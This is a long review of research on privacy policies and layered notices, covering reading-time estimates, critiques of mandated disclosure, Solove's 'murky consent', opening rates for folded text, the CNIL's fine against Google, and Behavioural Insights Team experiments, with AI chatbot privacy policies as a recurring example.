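- Total: 1,462 sites × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours

The estimate of 244 hours a year works out to 40 minutes a day. The estimate ranged from 181 to 304 hours, depending on the assumed length of the policies and number of sites. Skimming each policy for one basic fact would take 154 hours. The paper's conclusion mentions 201 hours, which doesn't match its calculation. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, also gives 244 hours, and quotes Cranor, who studies privacy policies, as saying that even she doesn't spend that long reading them.

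The number of websites is the weakest part of the estimate. People probably return to familiar sites more often over 12 months than over four weeks, so 1,462 may be too high. But even half as many sites would take 122 hours.

Policies have also grown. Research cited in *Murky Consent*, by the law professor Daniel Solove (2024), found that the policies of the 20 most-used apps of 2018 averaged 3,964 words. Reading policies of that length would take about 386 hours a year, assuming the same number of websites and the same reading speed. This is not a current estimate, because people's browsing habits have changed since 2008 and they now do much more through apps.

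The total also matters less to someone deciding whether to read one particular policy. OpenAI's 2,900-word policy from 2024 would take about 12 minutes to read, which might be worthwhile for someone who plans to discuss their health with a chatbot. The same person could skip a shoe shop's policy, but it is hard to know which policies contain something important before reading them.

### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument against disclosure

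In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticise any rule that makes a better-informed party give standard information to someone making a decision. They found several hundred such laws in just three American states. Privacy policies are one example, as are loan documents and medical consent forms.

The argument for these rules starts with how many steps must succeed for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, and companies must present them well. People must then notice the information, understand it, remember it and use it to decide. If there were five independent steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, disclosure would work only about a third of the time.

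Ben-Shahar and Schneider then argue that people often fail at these steps even when the stakes are high. In studies of medical consent, patients remember about a third of the basic information on open-ended questions and about half on multiple-choice ones. Many would also rather not decide. Patients in one study rated their desire for information at 80 out of 100 but their desire to make their own medical decisions at 33.

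They next describe what they call the accumulation problem. They imagine a man named Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he meets, from the warning on his toaster's cord to the terms of the news websites he visits. He falls asleep over his mortgage papers and misses half a football game. More information might help him if he had only one decision to make, but he has dozens.

They don't think simpler wording solves this. Technical terms pack complicated ideas into a few words, so explaining them in everyday language makes a text longer. One attempt to simplify the warning that American police give suspects about their rights put several of its parts into a single 32-word sentence.

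Finally, they argue that disclosure can leave people worse off. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often partly because the company hid it. If the company disclosed the term in the required form, the customer loses that argument. Lawmakers may also feel they have dealt with a problem once they require a notice about it.

Disclosure can also favour people who read carefully at everyone else's expense. The cable company Comcast gave customers 30 days to opt out of a clause that sent disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Only customers who found the clause could benefit from opting out, but Comcast could pass the cost of any lawsuits on to all its customers. Putting an opt-out from AI training in collapsed text has a similar effect, because the few people who find it can withhold their own conversations and still use a model trained on everyone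 else's.

Ben-Shahar (2014) later wrote that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". However, the 2010 paper describes an exception. The hygiene grades that Los Angeles County puts in restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. A first layer that reads "We train our models on your conversations" is almost as simple as a hygiene grade, so the argument is much stronger against a full policy than against one important fact shown at the right moment. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would reply that simple disclosures rarely stay simple, because lawmakers add to them after each new scandal.

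They don't offer a general replacement because they doubt that any single method could solve so many different problems. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they advise policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then what would help.

### An experiment on simpler notices

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested simpler privacy notices, using the presentation techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, as well as a warning box listing only the practices people least expect. According to a summary posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, the survey experiment measured whether people understood the disclosure, how willing they were to reveal personal information and what privacy rights they thought they had. None of the techniques made people better informed or changed their behaviour.

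Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, so the researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with him. To address this, they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, as the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes. This made it harder for them to adjust the experiment to fit the answer.

The warning-box result is a problem for supporters of layering because the box resembles the first layer that European regulators recommend. Ebert and colleagues did find gains from a short notice, but they compared people who saw it with people who saw no notice or only a link, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton compared different ways of presenting a disclosure. Both results could be right if getting people to see a notice matters much more than improving how it is presented.

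Ben-Shahar (2017) went further in testimony to the US Congress, saying his research showed that simplified disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies collecting their data. But one experiment that finds no difference can't rule out a small effect on consumers, and a survey of consumers can't show how companies would respond.

### Solove's "murky consent"

Solove agrees that people don't read privacy policies, but his main concern is the legal power that consent gives companies. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as when an invitation turns a trespasser into a dinner guest. A company gains this power even when the consent isn't meaningful.

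He argues that both common ways of obtaining consent fail. In the United States, companies often post a policy and treat everyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed, even though some people may never have seen it. The GDPR requires a clear action, such as a click, but a click doesn't show that the person understood the policy. When Ma and colleagues let parents consent without having to pass a comprehension test, 97.3% of those who scored below the pass mark consented.

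Solove thinks better information won't fix this. A short notice is too vague for people to judge the risks, and a long one is too difficult. People also start with false beliefs. In a Pew survey, 52% wrongly thought that having a privacy policy meant a company kept all the information it collected confidential. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says even he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. He would need to examine the company's security, contracts and algorithms, then do the same for thousands of other companies.

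He also thinks stricter consent procedures can backfire, because a recorded click may encourage a company to do more with the data. But he doesn't want to abolish consent. Some people happily exchange their data for discounts, and a government that decided every permitted use would have to control a huge number of everyday transactions.

His solution is to treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak permission that courts and regulators can overturn. Companies relying on it would have four duties:

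- use stricter methods of obtaining consent when the risks are higher, and never use trickery
- avoid uses of data that go against people's reasonable expectations
- put people's interests ahead of their own
- avoid unreasonable risks to individuals or society

Solove uses AI training as an example. Under many current laws, a company can start training on people's data after adding a sentence to its privacy policy. Under his proposal, that sentence wouldn't be enough if people couldn't reasonably expect the training, even if they had clicked Accept.

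This would hold companies closer to the fairly good treatment that people assume when they haven't seen a notice. But expectations can change. If every chatbot company trains on conversations, people may come to expect it without approving of it. Solove tries to avoid this problem by using an idealised standard of reasonable behaviour instead of people's actual beliefs, so regulators and courts would have to decide what is reasonable.

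He wants them to do so case by case, and considers the resulting uncertainty useful because it would make companies cautious. That uncertainty could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford legal advice and occasional penalties.

### Protection that does not depend on reading

A protective default changes what happens to people who do nothing. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had opted out of data sharing. Some of the rest may not have minded, and others may not have known they had a choice. If bank customers are any guide, a company that trains its chatbot on conversations by default will collect them from almost everyone, including people who would have objected. Keeping training off by default protects those people, but the company also loses data from people who wouldn't have minded.

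Companies can weaken a protective default by repeatedly asking people to change it. People already accept website cookies just to get rid of the pop-up, so a rule about defaults would probably also have to limit how often a company may ask and how it words the request.

Bans on surprising terms would go further, because a company couldn't get around them with a pop-up. For example, Solove's duties would invalidate many clauses that make customers give up their right to sue. A ban on training with private conversations would protect a person who never opened the settings, but it would also stop a patient who wanted to contribute medical conversations. Solove would still let companies seek real consent for unexpected uses, though he thinks it would be hard to get.

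Regulators could also check products before people use them. Solove points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which weighs a drug's benefits against its risks before approving it, and to car safety rules, which set a minimum standard but leave buyers plenty of choice. Cars may be the better comparison for chatbots, because a drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas a chatbot company can change its model and its terms at any time. A study Solove cites found that all 122 leading websites it examined reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. Regulators would struggle to approve every new version, but they could enforce a minimum standard for all of them.

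The evidence that these alternatives would work for AI services is more limited than the evidence that people ignore notices. Most of the evidence for the alternatives comes from other industries, where the harms are often easier to measure than the loss of privacy.

### Letting an AI assistant read the terms

People could also have software read the policies for them. An early attempt, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), let websites publish their policies in a code that browsers could compare with a user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but McDonald and Cranor noted that most people remained unfamiliar with it. AI assistants can read ordinary text, so companies don't need to write a special version for them.

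*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) tested an assistant that explains clauses and flags risks. People who used it understood data collection, sharing and storage periods significantly better than people who read the same policies without help, and took about as long. They were also more likely to refuse practices that conflicted with privacy preferences they had stated beforehand. That finding bears on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that information rarely improves decisions even when people understand it. The study compared the assistant with unassisted reading, so a well-written summary might have produced some of the same benefit.

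Other user studies have been smaller. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, gave 22 people a browser extension with a dashboard and a chat for follow-up questions. It made them more aware of privacy issues, but they found it hard to trust. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes a test of a similar tool, PRISMe, also with 22 participants. The two papers may report the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The PRISMe researchers focused on how people interpreted the explanations. After analysing all the tool's answers, they changed the chat to retrieve relevant text before responding.

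An assistant also has to be accurate. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) concluded that language models still made too many errors of interpretation to be an authoritative guide. It covered models available by early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The user studies measure what people learn from an assistant, not how often its answers are correct, so current assistants need separate accuracy tests.

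Even a perfect reader can't find information that a policy leaves out. If a company says that it shares data with "trusted partners", an AI assistant can point out that the phrase is vague but can't work out from the policy who the partners are. It also can't negotiate take-it-or-leave-it terms. And people may have good reason to be wary when a company's own chatbot explains the company's terms.

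Still, assistants weaken one of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's arguments. Some economists had suggested that a few careful readers could force companies to offer everyone better terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider replied that even sophisticated customers don't read, and that companies can give special treatment to the few who do. If millions of people had an assistant check the terms, careful reading would no longer be rare, and companies might compete to offer better terms, provided people were willing to switch.

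### Reasons to keep notices

Calo (2012) argues that lawmakers should study other kinds of notice before giving up on notice. He is especially interested in notices that people experience rather than read. Sovern, in *Calo's Against Notice Skepticism*, gives the example of a rule requiring phone cameras to make a shutter sound so that people know when someone is photographing them.

Calo also wants notices to be more specific. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011), he contrasted a general statement that a company may disclose data to the authorities with a warning that an email is about to become 180 days old, at which point the authorities would need only a subpoena to obtain it. A chatbot could similarly warn people who upload a medical record while training on their data is turned on.

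Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested simpler disclosures, not sounds or other experiences, so their results don't refute this proposal. A warning that appears only when relevant also adds less to the accumulation problem than another policy would. But the short notices that Ebert and colleagues placed beside individual app features did worse than a separate screen, and people may start to ignore warnings that appear too often. A sound can signal that a camera is working but can't easily convey what a company will do with the picture two years later.

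Daniel Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019) that disclosures are useful even if they don't produce meaningful consent. He also argues, on political grounds, that it would be unwise to give them up for stronger American privacy laws that may never pass. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, however, fear that requiring notices makes stronger laws less likely.

Full notices can also protect people who never read them. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a broken promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice, so an investigator can act on a sentence that millions of users skipped. Journalists and researchers who compare AI companies' policies also need the full text. Solove quotes the privacy lawyer Mike Hintze, who argues that short notices leave out important details and make companies less accountable.

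Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that consumer groups can get information without mandatory disclosures and often rely on their own product tests. This is less convincing for training data, because a consumer group can test whether a toaster overheats but can't easily tell from outside whether a company has trained a model on somebody's conversations. A regulator enforcing a ban on surprising uses would have the same difficulty, and would need companies to describe their practices in more detail than most users would want to read.

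## Do people open the folded text?

Supporters of layering expect people to open the folded text when they need the detail. Critics expect that almost nobody will open it. If the critics are right, very few people will read what a company folds away, however clearly it is written.

### How the opening rate affects understanding

The comprehension score for a folded term combines the scores of people who open the text and people who don't:

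understanding = (opening rate × openers' score) + (share who don't open × their score)

People who don't open the text still get some answers right, because they guess or already know the answers. They can also do worse than chance, as Ebert and colleagues' control group did on questions about intrusive practices.

Suppose a chatbot company puts the fact that its staff read some conversations under a heading. All the numbers in this example are assumed. If 20% of people open the section, 80% of them later answer a question about it correctly, and 30% of everyone else does too, the overall score is:

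(0.20 × 80%) + (0.80 × 30%) = 16% + 24% = 40%

If the company rewrote the section so well that everyone who opened it answered correctly, the score would rise only to 44%. Doubling the share of people who open it, without changing the text, would raise the score to 50%. The company could also move the sentence into the first layer, or into a pop-up like the one Anthropic showed Claude users about training, so that nobody had to open anything. If only 1% of people opened the section, the score would be 30.5%, and even a perfect rewrite would raise it by only 0.2 percentage points.

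Data from Ebert and colleagues fit this pattern. If the 2.5% of people who clicked the link had gained as much as those who saw the notice on its own screen, the whole group's average would have risen by about 0.05 correct answers, close to the measured gain of 0.09.

The formula can't predict the exact effect of a higher opening rate, because people choose whether to open the text. Those who do may be unusually worried about privacy and already know more about it. If a company persuades less interested people to click, the average score among openers may fall.

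### When the short layer leaves out the answer

McDonald and colleagues tested how well people answer questions when a layered policy's short layer doesn't contain the answer. In 2008 they gave each of 749 people one of 15 privacy policies and asked four questions about it, which people could answer with the policy in front of them. The policies came from six companies, whose names the researchers replaced with "Acme". Each person saw a company's fullText, a standardised report that software generated from the company's P3P code, or a layered policy. Microsoft and IBM had their own layered policies, and the researchers wrote one for the publisher O'Reilly following the Center for Information Policy Leadership's instructions.

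The hardest question was whether the company could use people's phone numbers for telemarketing. Only 28% of people with a layered policy answered correctly, compared with 39% of those with the full text and 61% of those with the standardised report. The possible answers were yes, no and "does not say", so random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. People who couldn't find the answer in the short layer could have continued to the full policy, but the researchers concluded from the scores that few did.

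The results for the three companies with layered policies show how much depended on the short layer:

| Question | Company | Full text | Layered | Standardised report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company telemarket? | Microsoft | 41% | 16% | 67% |
| | IBM | 42% | 33% | 82% |
| | O'Reilly | 26% | 34% | 55% |
| Is there a link for opting out of marketing emails? | Microsoft | 33% | 18% | 91% |
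| | IBM | 29% | 19% | 71% |
| | O'Reilly | 93% | 92% | 79% |

O'Reilly's short layer contained the opt-out text, and 92% of people answered the question about it correctly. They did about as well as people with the full text and took 2.2 minutes instead of 3.4. Microsoft's short layer included the phrase "use our Web form" but didn't explain that the form was for opting out, so people had to click the link to find out. IBM's layered policy had no opt-out link, so people had to work out that it was missing. Comparisons between formats are less reliable for this question because some versions of a company's policy included a link and others didn't.

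The formula gives an upper limit on how many people clicked through Microsoft's layered policy to answer the telemarketing question. With the layered policy, 16% of people answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who started with the full text. If those who clicked through were also 41% accurate, at most about 39% of people could have done so, even if everyone else answered incorrectly. This estimate is very rough because each group had only about 50 people.

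The telemarketing result is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The full-text average covers six companies and the layered average only three. For the three companies that had both, the full text scored about 35%, which narrows the gap with layered policies from 11 percentage points to seven. The researchers also marked "does not say" as wrong, although it could be a fair description of a vague policy. When they counted it as correct, the result of the significance test for this question changed. People who gave that answer were also better off than those who wrongly concluded that the company didn't telemarket, because they knew they hadn't found out.

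Even on the easiest question, whether the website used cookies, 69% of people who saw IBM's short layer answered correctly, compared with 86% of people given IBM's full text. The short layer's only mention of cookies was that people could turn them off in their browser.

People nevertheless agreed more strongly that the layered policies were easier to understand than most, rating them 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.4 for each of the other two formats. But they weren't significantly more confident in their own understanding, so this is only weak evidence that layering misleads people about how much they know.

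The standardised report, which did best on telemarketing, had nothing for participants to open. The version in public use put the most important information at the top and the details behind links. People in earlier tests had rarely expanded the details, so McDonald and colleagues displayed everything on one page for this study. They concluded that a layered notice effectively hides information unless the company can fit every topic people care about into the short layer.

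### How many people click when signing up

Participants in that study had questions to answer, but people signing up for a service usually don't. The Behavioural Insights Team cites estimates that from under 1% to about 20% of people signing up open the terms or privacy policy. Much of this variation may come from how the studies presented the text.

*I agree to the terms and conditions* (Steinfeld, 2016) used eye tracking to compare a policy shown by default with one behind a link. Almost 80% of the 64 people who saw only the link agreed without clicking it, according to a summary in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022). People who saw the 451-word policy by default looked at it for close to a minute, so showing the text got far more people to look at it.

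Opening rates are much lower when researchers observe ordinary browsing. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, which sets out what buyers may do with the software.

In a 2009 working paper with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues explained how they measured how often shoppers opened licence agreements. A research company had recruited American households that agreed to install software recording every web page they visited and how long they stayed. Many visitors to a software company's website only want a manual or technical help, so the researchers defined shoppers in three ways: people who viewed at least two pages, those who viewed at least five, and those who started to check out. The opening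 rate was about 0.1% or 0.2% under each definition. They counted anyone who spent more than one second on the licence page as a reader, so the share who actually read the agreement must have been lower.

These figures probably understate how many people would click at a chatbot's sign-up screen. The researchers excluded companies that made buyers click "I agree" during checkout, so nothing in the buying process drew attention to the licence. Some shoppers may also have known the terms from an earlier purchase. However, Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* used similar browsing data from 47,399 households and found that more prominent disclosure made almost no difference to how many people read these agreements.

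Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licence when the company was small or the software was free, which suggests they checked when they had more reason to be suspicious. Large AI companies might therefore get fewer clicks on their terms than unfamiliar ones, even if they collect far more data.

Bakos and colleagues also used their results to test the economists' idea that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. In one theoretical example, this required about a third of customers to be informed. The researchers estimated that losing every customer who read the licence would be cheaper for a software company than adding one customer-friendly term, such as maintenance and support. They thought this would probably hold even if ten times as many people read it.

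In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested a clickwrap by inviting people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. In their first study, with 543 students, 74% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Those who opened it spent a median of 14 seconds on it, although reading it would have taken about half an hour. Everyone had to view the terms of service, but 98% missed the clauses about sharing data with the US National Security Agency and giving up a first-born child as payment.

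Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that often expresses concern about online privacy in surveys. This time 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent a median of 24 seconds on a text that takes at least 26 minutes to read. In the same survey, participants estimated that they had spent more than 16 minutes reading Facebook's policy when they joined. The opening rate of 22.4% may be higher than it would be on real sites, because the experiment offered reading the policy as one of two options, next to "Sign Up!", while companies often make the policy link smaller than the button for joining.

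People who opened the privacy policy were much more willing to reject it. Of these 112 people, 43 (38%) did so. Their reading times didn't differ significantly from those of people who accepted it, so they didn't necessarily find something alarming in the text. People who were already wary may have been more likely both to open the policy and to reject it.

The older participants also had to view the terms of service, this time with a clause requiring them to give NameDrop a kidney. The median viewing time was 32 seconds, and 83.4% accepted. When the researchers asked about concerns, only four of the 500 people mentioned the clause. This doesn't properly test comprehension, because some people may have noticed the clause and dismissed it as a joke. But it suggests that making everyone open the text achieves little when it is nearly 5,000 words long and people want to get past it.

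### Persuading more people to click

The Behavioural Insights Team's second experiment tested whether different wording could raise the opening rate. The team showed 1,832 people a sign-up page for an online shop, with separate buttons about early access to sales, the brands the shop sold and its privacy policy. People had to tick a box agreeing to the policy but didn't have to open it.

About 16% of people opened the policy when the privacy button had ordinary wording. Adding a green "5 min read" label and a sentence saying the policy took less than five minutes to read raised this to about 33%. The team had worried that mentioning the time would put people off, and suggested that a "15 min read" label still might. This matters for AI companies because OpenAI's 2024 policy would take about 12 minutes to read.

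Two other messages had smaller effects. Telling people this was their last chance to read the policy before signing up raised the opening rate to about 23%. Addressing them by name and telling them they controlled who received their data raised it to about 20%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

All three messages increased the number of correct answers in the comprehension test, but the size of the increases didn't follow the opening rates. The "5 min read" label raised scores by 13.7%, the last-chance message by 19.7% and the message about control by 22%. These are relative increases, not percentage points.

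Most of the gain from the message about control can't have come from more people opening the policy. In two of the team's other experiments, people who saw the ordinary version answered about 3.4 of the eight questions correctly. If the starting point was similar here, a 22% increase would be about three-quarters of a question. The message led only about four more people in every 100 to open the policy. Even if each of them went from no correct answers to all eight, the average would rise by only about a third of a question.

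The same calculation makes the result for the "5 min read" label more plausible. The gain would average a little under half a question per person who saw the page. About 17 more people in every 100 opened the policy, so each of those 17 would have needed to answer nearly three more questions correctly to account for the whole gain.

The team analyzed the 431 people who opened the policy separately from the 1,401 who didn't. Among the openers, scores didn't differ significantly between messages, so the team couldn't confirm that some messages had made people read more carefully. Scores did differ among people who hadn't opened the policy, even though nothing in the messages could have helped them answer. The team suggested that this was due to chance, or that each message had led different kinds of people to open the policy, which also changed who was left in the group that didn't. The experiment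 is good evidence that a short label can double the opening rate, but much weaker evidence about how much this improves understanding.

In the team's first experiment, on the terms of an online shop, adding a summary of the key terms didn't significantly change how many people clicked through to the full version. The experiment showed no sign that a good first layer makes people less likely to open the rest, which a company might worry about.

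### Why some participants open almost everything

Some studies report far higher opening rates, including about 90% in Méndez and Such's study. Participants in that study took an open-book test, so opening the text was part of the task, as it is for someone searching a chatbot's help pages for the setting that deletes old conversations.

Most of the Behavioural Insights Team's participants left the privacy policy closed, even though they were paid for correct answers. They chose which buttons to press before seeing the questions, and may not have expected any about the policy.

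Even people who know what question they need to answer don't always open the full text. McDonald and colleagues' participants often seem to have answered from the short layer alone. A bare list of headings makes it obvious that the answer must be underneath, but a short layer written in complete sentences can look like the whole notice. If it doesn't mention telemarketing, people may take that as a "no".

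High opening rates in studies are therefore better evidence of what people do when looking something up than when signing up. With the assumed scores from the earlier example, the overall score would be 75% if 90% of people opened the text, but 30.5% if only 1% did. Researchers could report either score for the same notice, depending on what they asked participants to do.

### When a regulator counts the clicks

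France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, examined what people saw when they set up a new Android phone and created a Google account. In January 2019 it fined Google €50 million, partly because of how many steps people needed to find information (CNIL, 2019).

Google argued that it had followed the European guidelines on layering. Its first layer was a summary of its privacy policy and terms, with links to the details. Google also offered a privacy check-up and a dashboard where people could review their settings. The CNIL replied that people could use these tools only after creating an account and only on their own initiative, whereas the GDPR requires companies to inform people when collecting their data.

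The CNIL counted five actions to find out how Google used personal data to choose adverts, and six to find information about location tracking. For adverts, a person had to read the summary, click "More options" and then "Learn more". The page that opened gave only a partial description, so the person had to return to the summary, open the full privacy policy and read its section on personalised services.

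Finding out how long Google kept data took four clicks. The link was under "Export and delete your information", which the CNIL considered an unclear heading for that topic, so even someone willing to click could easily have looked in the wrong place.

On 19 June 2020, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), rejected Google's appeal against the fine. The court agreed that Google had split up the information in a way that made it less clear and harder to reach. It noted that the link about how long Google kept data was on the 68th page of the privacy policy. The decision made the fine final, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *French Highest Administrative Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine Against Google* (2020).

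The CNIL accepted that putting everything in the first layer would be counterproductive, and the court confirmed that the CNIL hadn't required it. The decisions didn't condemn layering or set a maximum number of clicks. The fine also covered information that was incomplete even in the deepest layer, and consent to personalised adverts that Google had obtained through a pre-ticked box.

Reducing six actions to two would help people who are looking for an answer, but not those who never open the first link. Another part of the ruling matters more for them. The court found Google's first layer too general, given how much data the company collected and how far it intruded on people's privacy. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that trains on private conversations would need to make the extent of that training clear before anyone clicks.

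## Does layout change what readers understand?

If few people open folded text, showing it without requiring a click should raise comprehension. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this, but several of its designs also selected or shortened the text. The table sorts the main comparisons by what the team changed. Each percentage is the change in the average number of correct answers relative to people who saw the ordinary version.

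| Setting | What the team changed | Steps involved | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop | Showed the full terms in a scroll box instead of behind a link | Unfolding | +26% |
| Clothing shop | Added four key terms as questions and answers, with the rest behind a link | Selecting, shortening and unfolding | +36% |
| Pet insurance | Put seven visible points behind headings | Folding | −4% (not significant) |
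| Phone contract | Cut the terms by half | Shortening | +1% (not significant) |
| Phone contract | Cut the terms by half and put a summary table on top | Selecting and shortening | +2% (not significant) |
| Room-sharing website | Added examples explaining four of the terms | Selecting | +1% (not significant) |

Both large gains came from the clothing shop, the only one of these settings where people who got the ordinary version had to click to see any terms.

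### Bringing text into view

In the clothing shop experiment, 1,812 participants saw a check-out page. With only a link to the terms, people answered 42% of the eight questions correctly. When the team put the same terms in a scrollable box on the page, the score rose to 54%. Only a small part of the text fitted on the screen at once, but people could start reading without clicking.

Because the wording stayed the same, this test nearly isolates the effect of unfolding. Readers answered about one more question out of eight correctly, compared with about two more for the much shorter notice that Ebert and colleagues tested.

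The Behavioural Insights Team's guide for businesses, *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), cites an earlier study that helps explain the result. Only 9.4% of visitors to mock websites opened the terms when doing so was optional, but 77.9% said they had at least scanned them when the terms appeared by default. People may exaggerate how much they read, but probably not by enough to explain that difference.

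Two other versions of the check-out page briefly summarized four terms, including how long customers had to return an item and who paid the postage, one with icons and the other with questions and answers. They raised scores to 57% and 58%, significantly more than the scroll box did. According to the guide, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found a similar relative gain when it added an icon summary to a retail website's terms.

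Most of the improvement was on the terms in the summaries. People who saw either summary answered 81% more of those questions correctly than people who saw only the link. On terms not in the summaries, the scroll box raised scores by 15% and the question-and-answer version by 8%, while the icon version had no significant effect.

Based on these percentages, the question-and-answer summary added roughly one extra correct answer on the four selected terms and less than a fifth of one on the rest. The scroll box added about 0.6 on the selected terms and 0.3 on the rest. The summary was therefore more useful to a customer who wanted to know whether returning a T-shirt in the shop would bring a refund or a credit note, while the scroll box, which kept the full terms in view, was slightly more useful to one whose parcel got lost in the post.

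The summaries' lead over the scroll box is less secure than the headline figures suggest, because it disappeared when the team included another 1,832 people who had taken part in a different experiment first. Those people's results were worse. Among them, the summaries added less than 0.2 of a correct answer, while the scroll box still added almost 0.6 (calculated from the team's figures). With everyone combined, all three designs added about 0.7.

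The team preferred the results from people who hadn't just done another experiment, which is reasonable because shoppers haven't usually just taken a comprehension test. But many people reach a chatbot's notice after clicking through several other screens, and they may have little patience left. The evidence for showing text is stronger than the evidence that a summary works better than the full terms.

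### Putting visible points behind headings

The pet insurance experiment comes closest to testing folding by itself. Its 1,867 participants imagined they wanted to insure a cat and filled in three web forms. In the ordinary version, a paragraph below the first form gave the main points of the website's privacy policy and linked to the rest.

For the folded version, the team put the paragraph's seven points in a list with headings such as "Newsletters" and "Our commission model", and people had to click to read each point. Another group saw the points in seven open boxes with icons. A third group saw the original paragraph and, as they typed, pop-ups explaining how the company would use each piece of information.

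The team asked four questions about the main points and four about terms that appeared only in the full policy. It also asked people how confident they were in their understanding.

| Version | All questions | Main points | Other terms | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded headings | −4.2% (not significant) | −8.2% (weak evidence) | No significant change | −4.0% (weak evidence) |
| Open boxes with icons | +6.8% | +8.2% (weak evidence) | No significant change | No significant change |
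| Pop-ups and paragraph | +8.9% | No significant change | +10.0% | No significant change |

"Weak evidence" here means a p-value between .05 and .10. The team treated these breakdowns as secondary because testing many results makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance.

Overall, people who saw the folded headings gave an average of 0.14 fewer correct answers out of eight than people who saw the paragraph. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.36 fewer correct answers to 0.08 more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that folding harms understanding, but it makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely.

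The project's documents differ on whether collapsible notices help. The Behavioural Insights Team's literature review, *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), written before the experiments, listed them among the promising techniques. After the experiments, the team's guide for businesses said they had decreased understanding, which is a stronger claim than a non-significant result supports. The guide added that they might work in other circumstances.

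How much folding reduces understanding also depends on the layout it replaces. People who saw the open boxes gave about 0.37 more correct answers than people who saw the folded headings, even though both versions split the paragraph into seven parts. The team didn't test this difference, but the published standard errors suggest it is unlikely to be due to chance. The icons may explain some of the difference. Replacing a dense paragraph with folded headings might reduce understanding only a little, but open boxes look better than either.

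The loss from folding might have been so small for two reasons. Participants expected payment for correct answers, so they had more reason to click on seven headings than someone buying insurance. And the visible paragraph was at the bottom of a form they had to fill in, so many of them may never have read it. If so, folding it couldn't have reduced their understanding. The team doesn't report how many people opened the headings, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

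The pop-up result fits the idea that just-in-time notices work better when they are hard to miss. Oddly, though, the gain was largest on terms the pop-ups didn't cover. The team suggests that the pop-ups made people read more carefully. But only about 10% of participants opened the full policy, and the pop-ups didn't significantly change that share. Those few readers would have had to do much better to produce the whole gain, so some of it may be chance.

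People who saw the folded list of headings rated themselves, if anything, slightly less confident, so folding didn't seem to give them a false sense of understanding. Across all participants, however, confidence had almost no relationship with the number of correct answers (a correlation of .02), so this company would have learned almost nothing about users' understanding by asking them whether they understood.

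The open boxes significantly reduced people's trust in the company and their interest in its product. The team suspects that some icons, including a pound sign, made it more obvious that the company earned money from people's data. In the phone contract experiment, people who understood more tended to trust the company less and be less interested in its contract, although the team warns against assuming that understanding caused this. A company that chooses the layout with the most sign-ups could therefore end up with one that people understand less well.

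### Selecting and shortening visible text

In the phone contract experiment, everyone could see the full terms without clicking. The ordinary version had 1,440 words and would take about five and a half minutes to read. Cutting it to 700 words, or about three minutes, made almost no difference to comprehension. The shorter version may still be worthwhile because it would save people time without measurably reducing what they understand.

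Shortening a notice may work better when the result is short enough to read in one go. Ebert and colleagues cite an experiment with a fictitious social network in which people remembered more from a policy of about 300 words, roughly a minute's reading, than from one of about 2,000.

Simpler wording barely changed average scores. For the room-sharing website, the team shortened words and sentences until a standard formula put the text at about the reading level of a 14-year-old instead of a university graduate. Scores rose by 17% among people with few or no qualifications, but the team chose to examine this group only after seeing the main results. The increase disappeared when the group included people with A-levels, the exams British students usually take at 18.

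The guide describes a study in which researchers had more success with documents about social services. Replacing difficult words and splitting long sentences didn't help, but comprehension improved when professional writers made the documents as clear as they could. Readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so they can't detect a missing explanation. "We may use content to improve our services" would score well on such a formula, but chatbot users wouldn't learn from it that the company trains models on their conversations.

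Highlighting selected terms helped people understand those terms, but sometimes reduced their understanding of the others. The summary table at the top of the shortened phone contract answered five of the eight questions. It raised scores on those five by 7% and lowered scores on the other three by 7%. On the room-sharing website, examples raised scores by 10% on the four terms they illustrated. Scores on the other terms fell, but not significantly. In both cases, the average score across all eight questions hardly changed.

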